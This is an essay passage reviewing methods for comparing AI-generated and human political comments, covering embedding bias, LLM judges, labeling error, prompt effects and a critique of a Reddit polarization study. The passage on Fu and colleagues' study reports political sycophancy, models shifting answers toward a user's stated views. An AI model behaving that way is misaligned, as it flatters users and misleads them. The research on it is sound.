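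The best evidence on embeddings comes from search engines. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 14 collections that paired human passages with machine-written versions of the same content. The five models trained to match search queries with relevant passages ranked the machine-written versions higher in every collection, though not always by a significant margin. Results were mixed for general-purpose embedding models, which researchers more often use to compare comments. GTE usually ranked the machine-written text higher, while BCE usually ranked the human text higher.

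Training seems to explain much of the preference. Huang and colleagues started with three models that hadn't been trained on search data and trained them on a large collection of queries and relevant passages. The preferences of all three shifted toward machine-written text. The relevant passages in that collection tended to be more predictable and have slightly rarer words than the others, and machine-written passages differed from human ones in the same ways. The models may therefore have learned to treat this writing style as a sign of relevance.

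Huang and colleagues also found that the machine-written and human versions of a passage differed in a fairly consistent direction in the embedding space. This could also affect comparisons of comments, although nobody has tested this. Two human replies would share a style that a generated reply lacks, so the generated reply could score below the human ceiling even if it made exactly the same point as the real one. Researchers could estimate the effect by having a model paraphrase one of the two human replies and measuring how far their similarity falls. If it falls from 0.45 to 0.38, a generated reply that scores 0.38 may match the content as well as a second person's reply would.

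### When a language model is the judge

Many researchers now use language models as judges, and some use the same model both to write the comments and to label them. Experiments have often found that models prefer their own answers to those of other models, but a model's own answer may also be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by subtracting independent reference judgments from the model's scores, and finds that larger models tend to favor themselves less.

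In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested another explanation, that judges make more mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves. They repeated four earlier studies, took the cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse one, and replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, its mistakes came from difficulty with the question and not from bias toward its own answers.

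Confusion accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost their statistical significance. Some bias remained. One small Gemma judge chose its own inferior answer 22.9 percentage points more often than the replacement.

Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from labeling stance, and a model could prefer its own prose without misjudging which candidate a comment supports. Still, the finding suggests that a judge is more likely to mislabel political comments because they are hard to interpret than because it prefers its own prose, and the hard comments are more often the human ones. Switching to a different judge would not fix this. In Cirulli and colleagues' study, GPT-4 labeled GPT-4-turbo's comments using a prompt whose only example linked opposition to an insult, and another company's model might have made the same mistakes.

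Having two models label both their own and each other's comments can help isolate self-preference. Suppose model X labels 60% of its own comments and 50% of model Y's as supportive. If Y labels 50% of each set as supportive, X may be treating its own text differently. If Y's percentages match X's for both sets, self-preference is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but only hand labels can show whether the models' labels are correct.

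*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on political judging. Sycophancy is the tendency of models to adjust their answers to a user's views. The study had 13 models comment on short news items for users whose politics the prompt described. Three language models, two of which were also among the 13 being tested, were assigned to score each response from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Three people also rated 100 responses from −3 to +3. Their average scores correlated with the model judges' average scores at 0.626.

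With a correlation of 0.626, the judges' scores account for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. This is enough to find a large shift across hundreds of responses but not to label single comments reliably. Fu and colleagues deliberately took the sample from the condition in which the judges agreed least, so the correlation might have been higher in other conditions. The human raters must also have disagreed at times, which would lower the correlation even if the judges were excellent.

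A correlation also can't reveal a constant bias, such as scoring every response too far to the right. Fu and colleagues assume that any such bias is about the same in every condition and therefore cancels when they subtract one condition's scores from another's. The sample came from a single condition, so it can't show whether that assumption holds. It also contained no human-written text, so it can't show whether the judges would score people's comments with the same bias.

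### How labeling choices change conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labeling tasks, including stance and political ideology, from 21 published social science studies, using 18 language models and several wordings of each prompt. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

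The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. When a result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, the error rate approached 70%. Ideology was among the riskiest tasks, with error rates over 65% for some models and prompts, compared with 5% for detecting humor. These were 2025 models, and newer ones are probably more accurate, but a model's accuracy explained only a small part of the risk, so a good benchmark score offers little protection.

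Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reverse 68.3% of the real differences, by choosing among the models and prompts. The wording of the prompt had very little effect on the average risk of error. But rewording a prompt moves results in unpredictable directions, so someone who tries enough wordings can keep the one that gives the answer they want. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the model and prompt before looking at the results, or by reporting every version they tried.

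Most of these hypotheses compared two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. Comparing human and generated comments may be riskier, because the two groups differ in features that affect a classifier, such as spelling and explicitness.

Baumann and colleagues also tested corrections based on hand labels. Design-based supervised learning reduced false positives to the expected rate but raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Differences are missed because the hand-labeled samples are small. With 100 hand labels per source and a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap between two sources has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so a real gap of 10 points will often go undetected. An uncorrected analysis of 100,000 machine labels appears far more precise, but its margin of error doesn't include the classifier's bias. Baumann and colleagues found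 false positives about 10% of the time when they used 100 human labels alone, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and machine labels.

### Differences that come from the prompt

Hand labels can correct errors in measuring the comments, but not the effect of a prompt that made the model write something unrepresentative. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) shows how large this effect can be by comparing two ways of writing test prompts on six political topics. Templated prompts insert a fixed phrase into a standard sentence, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other prompts in full, modeling them on real users' messages. GPT 5.4 mini answered both sets, and three other language models scored each response from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral.

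The same model scored differently on the two sets of prompts. On prompts meant to be neutral, its responses averaged 0.48 points from neutral with the templates and 0.07 with the prompts written by Claude. On neutral requests for information about climate change, the averages were −1.63 with the templates and −0.39 with Claude's prompts, where negative scores mean treating climate change as urgent. A researcher using the templates would conclude that the model takes a strong side on climate change, while one using Claude's prompts would find only a mild leaning.

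Chalkidis traces most of the difference to the inserted phrases. The neutral phrase for climate change included "the appropriate policy response", which implies that a response is needed. The phrase for the war in Ukraine contained "the Russian invasion", which many readers would take as criticism of Russia. These two topics accounted for 85% of the gap between the methods on neutral prompts. When the prompts favored one side, the methods still differed by 0.41 points on average, but in no consistent direction.

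Chalkidis had too few real prompts to measure how the model responds to them, so we can't be certain that the prompts written by Claude give a more accurate picture than the templated ones. But people rated the Claude prompts about as likely as the real ones to have come from a real user, and rated the templated ones as less likely.

The gap would remain even if the labels were perfectly accurate in both conditions, because the model did write different responses. A study that uses a model to imitate political commenters has the same weakness. A prompt that asks for a reply "about the border crisis" suggests that there is a crisis, and may produce more support for a border bill than a prompt that only shows the thread. The real commenters never saw that phrase. Researchers can measure the effect by generating the comments with several reasonable wordings and reporting the range. If support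 for the bill varies from 45% to 60% across wordings, a ten-point gap between the model and the real commenters may be due to the prompt alone.

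## What to do when the measures disagree

Suppose a model has written 1,000 replies about the border bill. The same share support the bill as in the human set, but far fewer are angry, and their average embedding similarity to the real replies is only 0.4. A researcher could call this model accurate, too calm or mediocre, depending on which result they emphasize. They need to find out why the results differ before judging the model.

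### Four causes and how to tell them apart

The measures may disagree because they work at different levels. In this example, the stance result compares two whole sets, while the similarity score compares individual replies. The model could have written the right number of supportive replies but put them in the wrong threads. The researcher can check this by comparing stance at the level of individual replies too, counting how many pairs share a stance. If pairs agree no more often than they do after shuffling, the two results don't conflict, because the model matched the forum's overall mix of stances but not the stances of individual replies.

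Altenburger and colleagues compared the same Facebook comments both in pairs and as a whole set. Adding users' ages, genders and friendships to the prompt barely changed how closely each generated comment matched the tone of its human counterpart. They also estimated how tone depended on those characteristics across the whole set, such as how much more insulting men's comments were than women's. The added information significantly changed 21 of these 64 relationships. Of those 21, 17 moved further from the human pattern, a shift that comparing only the pairs would mostly have missed.

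When measures disagree, one of them may be wrong. People can check by labeling a random sample of comments from each source by hand. If a gap in anger between machine-generated and human comments disappears with the hand labels, the sentiment scorer created it. Reading only the comments where two measures conflict is a quick way to see what is going wrong, but it can't show how large the error is because it leaves out the comments that both measures got wrong.

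Alternatively, the measures may be accurate but capture different things. Stance agreement can be 90% while embedding similarity is only 0.4, because similarity also depends on wording and length. The researcher can test this by replacing the generated replies with a second set of human replies to the same posts. If those also score 90% and 0.4, the model did as well as a person on both measures.

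The remaining possibility is that the model really matches people in one respect and not in another. The evidence is strong if the disagreement remains when both measures work at the same level, hand labels confirm it, and it doesn't appear when a second set of human replies is compared with the first. For example, if 40% of the replies in each human set are angry and only 10% of the model's are, the model produces angry replies less often than people do. The researcher should then repeat the comparison with new threads and another reasonable prompt.

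Measures can disagree for several reasons at once. For example, if hand labeling reduces the gap in anger from 30 points to 15, measurement error accounted for only half of the gap, and the rest still needs explaining.

### Two methods for one concept

Psychologists have a standard way to check whether two measures capture different concepts. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed using one table of correlations to check whether different methods of measuring the same concept agree (convergent validity) and whether measures of different concepts agree no more than they should (discriminant validity). *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to factory work, lists their criteria. The most useful one here is that measures of the same concept by different methods should agree more than measures of different concepts by the same method.

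Suppose a researcher measures stance and sentiment twice in each of 1,000 comments. First, a prompted language model returns both labels in a single answer. Then an entailment model labels stance, and VADER scores sentiment. The table gives invented correlations between the four sets of results.

| | Stance, prompted model | Sentiment, prompted model | Stance, entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|
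| Sentiment, prompted model | 0.6 | | |
| Stance, entailment model | 0.5 | 0.25 | |
| Sentiment, VADER | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The two methods correlate moderately on each concept, at 0.5. But the prompted model's stance labels correlate more strongly with its own sentiment labels, at 0.6, which fails the criterion. With the separate tools, stance and sentiment are only weakly correlated, at 0.2. Tone is probably influencing the prompted model's stance labels, or stance is influencing its sentiment labels. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) sets a stricter standard, requiring correlations for the same trait to exceed the others by more than 0.40 on average. No gap in this table is larger than 0.3.

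*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tended to label positive texts as support and negative texts as opposition, even when that was wrong. Warning the models in the prompt that sentiment was a misleading clue did little to help. Both models are now old, so the result shows how the error arises but not how common it is today.

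People make similar mistakes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect, in which one impression of an essay influences several of its scores. The leftover correlation between scores averaged 0.26 across 12 language models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Some human raters showed almost none, while others showed about as much as the average model. Ideally, then, the people who label stance should not also label tone.

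The 0.2 from the separate tools isn't necessarily the right answer either, because errors in two unrelated tools weaken the correlation between them. If each tool has a correlation of 0.7 with the truth and their errors are independent, then

observed correlation = 0.7 × 0.7 × true correlation,

so the true correlation is 0.2 / 0.49, or about 0.41. The prompted model overstates the relation between stance and sentiment, and the separate tools understate it. The researcher should also make one table for human comments and another for generated ones, since the relation may differ between them.

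Few researchers check discriminant validity, which means checking that they haven't measured a related concept by mistake. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 50 measurement tasks that researchers had given language models, from 27 papers in leading journals. Those researchers compared the results with another measurement of the same concept in about 38 tasks and reported no validation for eight. They rarely checked discriminant validity. The practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reported no such checks.

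To test whether a model measures how safe people feel in their neighborhood, Desai and colleagues suggest giving it comments that complain about the neighborhood but not about safety. The equivalent test for stance uses comments from angry supporters and cheerful opponents. A labeler that does well on comments in general but badly on these is relying on tone.

Researchers can also edit comments to see which labels change. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered either the meaning of a text or only its style, then had language models judge both versions. The judges scored 0.945 for staying stable when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the meaning changed. For political comments, a researcher could rewrite an angry comment politely without changing its side, then reverse its side without changing its tone. The first edit should change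 only the sentiment label, and the second only the stance label.

### More divided and more polite?

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (January 2026, revised August 2026), Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues may have found a real split between position and tone. They compare comments on Reddit's r/politics before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, whereas most of the research covered so far compares generated comments with human ones. They conclude that liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, while both groups became less hostile.

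They measured political slant by comparing comments with speeches in the US Congress. Phrases that Democrats used more often in 2021, such as "gun violence", count as liberal, and those Republicans used more often, such as "illegal immigrants", count as conservative. Each phrase has a weight, and the weights of a comment's phrases determine its score, from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). Anyone can see which phrases produced a score.

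However, it measures which party's vocabulary a comment shares, which can differ from the comment's stance. "Money laundering" is on the Republican list, so a comment accusing Trump of it would move toward the conservative end. A comment arguing that high gas prices aren't Biden's fault would too. Authors the method classed as conservative wrote 61% of the comments by non-neutral authors, which is surprising for a forum widely regarded as left-leaning.

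The measure also can't place at least half of the comments, which scored exactly 0, presumably because they contained no listed phrase. Wang and colleagues found positive, statistically significant relationships between the scores and those of all seven other political classifiers they tested, but with 6.9 million posts and comments, even a negligible relationship is significant. The strongest one explained about 0.1% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.03. This is very weak convergent validity for single comments, though averages over many comments might agree better.

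### A change in the wrong year

Wang and colleagues compared the three months before November 30, 2022 with the three months after, and made the same comparison for the previous year to allow for seasonal changes. Their estimate is the difference between the two changes. They classed each author as liberal, neutral or conservative by the average slant of the author's comments between June 1 and December 1, 2021. The table shows the two changes separately, which can be calculated from the published estimates. The less active authors are the bottom 90% by number of comments.

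| Authors | Change in 2021–22 | Change in 2022–23 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Liberal, less active | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
| Conservative, less active | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

Slant hardly changed when ChatGPT came out. Almost all of the estimate comes from the year before, when both groups moved toward the center. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is relative to 2021, not an absolute divergence, but still attribute it to ChatGPT.

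A likelier explanation is regression to the mean. The "before" months of 2021 fall entirely within the period that the researchers used to classify authors. Someone who happened to mention gas prices twice that October could be classified as conservative, then talk about something else in December and score near 0 again. Across thousands of authors, this looks like movement toward the center. It wouldn't happen in the 2022–23 comparison, because both the before and after months fall outside the classification period.

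This would also explain why the effect was largest among less active authors, whose averages are based on fewer comments and so vary more by chance. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that the less active authors used ChatGPT more.

One of the researchers' own checks supports the simpler explanation. They moved the assumed release date back a year, when ChatGPT could have had no effect. The estimate should have been close to zero, but it was +0.0033 for liberals and −0.0030 for conservatives, about as large as the main result and in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence against an existing trend toward polarization, but regression to the mean would also produce it, because the earlier date puts the classification period in the other half of the comparison. Moving the date back six months gave a similar reversal.

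The researchers also averaged comments by author, excluded the most prolific authors and tried other cutoffs for who counted as liberal or conservative. The result held in all of these checks, but none of them removes the overlap. Classifying authors by comments from before September 2021 would remove it.

Comparing with other forums in the same months would also help. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, made such a comparison and repeated it for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Posts in forums for casual questions fell 18% relative to hobby forums after the release, but they had been falling at that rate for years, so the drop alone doesn't show an effect of ChatGPT.

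### Which comments ChatGPT helped to write

To explain the division, Wang and colleagues compared human comments with those that ChatGPT had probably helped to write. They used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 and classed the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as model-assisted. The detector gave the average comment only a 29% probability of being human, although people wrote most of the sample before ChatGPT was available, so it is plainly unreliable on short Reddit comments. The researchers chose the 30% cutoff themselves, and it is not an estimate of how many people used ChatGPT.

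Other estimates are much lower. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, found that machine-generated text on r/politics peaked at 1.28% of comments in September 2023. They counted only long comments that their detector rated almost certainly machine-generated, so they must have missed some. Ibrahim and Zaki tested the same detector on comments of known origin. It ranked a machine-generated comment above a human one 55% to 79% of the time, depending on which model wrote the comment, compared with 50% for guessing.

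Wang and colleagues found that "assisted" replies moved more than other replies toward the slant of the post or comment they answered. They attribute this to sycophancy, but the replies they class as assisted are also longer, so they have more room to repeat phrases from the post. A reply that says "illegal immigration" isn't a problem contains the same conservative phrase as a post that says it is. The slant measure would count this as agreement, and the detector would class the reply as ChatGPT-assisted. The results were similar when the researchers moved the detector's cutoff to 10% and 50%, but if the detector mainly picks out long, fluent comments, it does so at any cutoff.

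The decline in hostility doesn't depend on the detector, and regression to the mean is less of a concern because the researchers didn't classify authors by tone. But the decline is very small. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, from an average of 0.173. Wang and colleagues compare this to moving a typical comment to the 20th percentile, which sounds like a large change only because half of all comments score below 0.003. Hostility, which they measured by how close a comment's words are to "hate" in an embedding space, fell by 0.004.

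The midterm elections took place on November 8, 2022, so only the "before" months included a campaign. The researchers tested other dates for slant but report no such tests for hostility. They found the same decline in comments they classed as human and suggest that ChatGPT made the whole forum more polite, but the end of the campaign could also have done that.

The study may therefore show position and tone changing separately, but the evidence that tone calmed slightly is much stronger than the evidence that positions grew more divided. Labeling stance by hand in a few hundred comments from each period would be a good first step toward settling the question.

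### What common patterns allow researchers to conclude

The table covers four patterns that often appear in comparisons of generated and human comments. It assumes that researchers have already checked the labels by hand.

| Pattern | Reasonable conclusion | Conclusion to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Stance matches, but tone differs | The model reproduces the balance of opinion | The model reproduces the debate |
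| Stance and tone match, but a classifier can separate the sets | Opinion and mood are about right overall | The comments are interchangeable |
| Similarity is high, but stance is opposed | The comments discuss the same subject | The model captured the person's view |
| Averages match, but individuals don't | The model describes this forum as a whole | The model can stand in for its users |

A difference in tone matters little to someone counting supporters of a bill, but a lot to someone studying how quarrels grow.

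If the machine-generated and human comments can be separated even though their stance and tone match, the cause may be trivial, such as punctuation. The two sets may also give different reasons for their positions, which would be a serious flaw in a study of which arguments persuade people.

When paired comments have high embedding similarity but opposed stances, a sample of about 50 pairs is worth reading. Some will contain sarcastic comments that the stance classifier mislabeled. For the others, any political conclusion should give the hand-checked stance priority over the similarity score.

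Matching averages can also be a coincidence. Suppose half of a forum's users support a bill, and a model writes supportive comments half the time regardless of which user it is imitating. Its average matches the forum's, but if supporters later become 80% of the users, the model will still produce 50% support. Comparing the averages separately for known supporters and opponents would have shown that the model ignores whom it is imitating, even while the overall averages matched.

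### A procedure for reporting

Most of these problems are easier to avoid than to repair. A researcher can take the following steps, the first two before generating any comments:

1. Name the quantity of interest. "Realism" is too vague, but "the share of replies in these threads that support the border bill" can be measured. For 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues reviewed, the researchers gave the model no definition of the concept beyond a word or short phrase.
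2. Choose the measure and level that fit this quantity. A share of supporters calls for stance labels and a comparison of whole sets. Embedding similarity can be reported too, but it shouldn't decide the result.
3. Have people label a sample from both sources, and use the labels to correct the automatic ones.
4. Report each measure separately, with a floor and a human ceiling.
5. Repeat the analysis with other models, prompts and thresholds, and report all the results.

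The choice of labelers matters in the third step. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one language model's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two groups of people. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers, although each group's average ratings were reliable. Regular users of a political forum may likewise understand its jokes differently from hired students, so researchers should say who did the labeling.

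Rerunning the same prompt is not enough for the fifth step. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) notes that a prompt asking whether a text mentions AI safety doesn't necessarily measure how concerned its author is about AI safety. Repeating the prompt can't reveal that mismatch. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a language model's labels as probabilistic, dependent on context and potentially biased. Repeated runs mainly reveal the random variation.

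Changing the model affects scores more for some concepts than for others. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven companies scored 1,946 discussions between executives and financial analysts. Their scores agreed most on sentiment and innovation, and least on integrity and how specific the answers were. So even if models' scores agree on the tone of political comments, they may differ on ideology. Baumann and colleagues write that requiring a result to hold across several independent setups makes a false finding harder to manufacture.

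This invented example shows what a report might contain. The last column gives each result as a share of the distance from the floor to the human ceiling.

| Measure | Floor | Generated and human | Two human sets | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same stance | 50% | 57% | 64% | 50% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 80% |
| Classifier accuracy (lower is better) | 100% | 82% | 55% | 40% |

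The floors for the first two measures come from shuffled pairs, and the floor for the third is perfect separation. The model stays on topic nearly as well as a person, but is much worse at choosing the right side or sounding like the forum's users.

### Whether to combine the measures

Averaging the last column gives the model a single score of 57%. Such a score is useful to a researcher choosing among hundreds of prompts, who can't weigh three results for each one by hand. Fixing the formula in advance also stops people from emphasizing whichever measure makes their model look best.

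Very different models can get the same score. A second model that covered 90% of the distance for stance, 60% for similarity and 20% for classifier accuracy would also average 57%, but it would be far better than the first for estimating opinion and far easier to detect. If stance counts double, the second model scores higher, 65% to 55%. If classifier accuracy counts double, the first scores higher, 53% to 48%. The ranking depends on the weights, and statistics alone can't determine them because the right weights depend on what the comments are for.

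A combined score can also hide the most interesting result. Wang and colleagues reported that ideological division and hostility changed in opposite directions, and one of these findings relied on a much weaker measure. If they had averaged the two into one index of polarization, readers would have seen a small overall change and missed both facts.

Combining several measures of the same concept is more defensible than combining measures of different concepts. Three stance classifiers that make different mistakes will usually be more accurate together than separately. For different concepts, it is safer to set a minimum standard on each measure and then rank the models that pass by the quantity being studied. A researcher studying anger, for example, could reject any model whose share of supporters is more than five points from the human share, then choose the remaining model whose level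 of anger is closest to the forum's.
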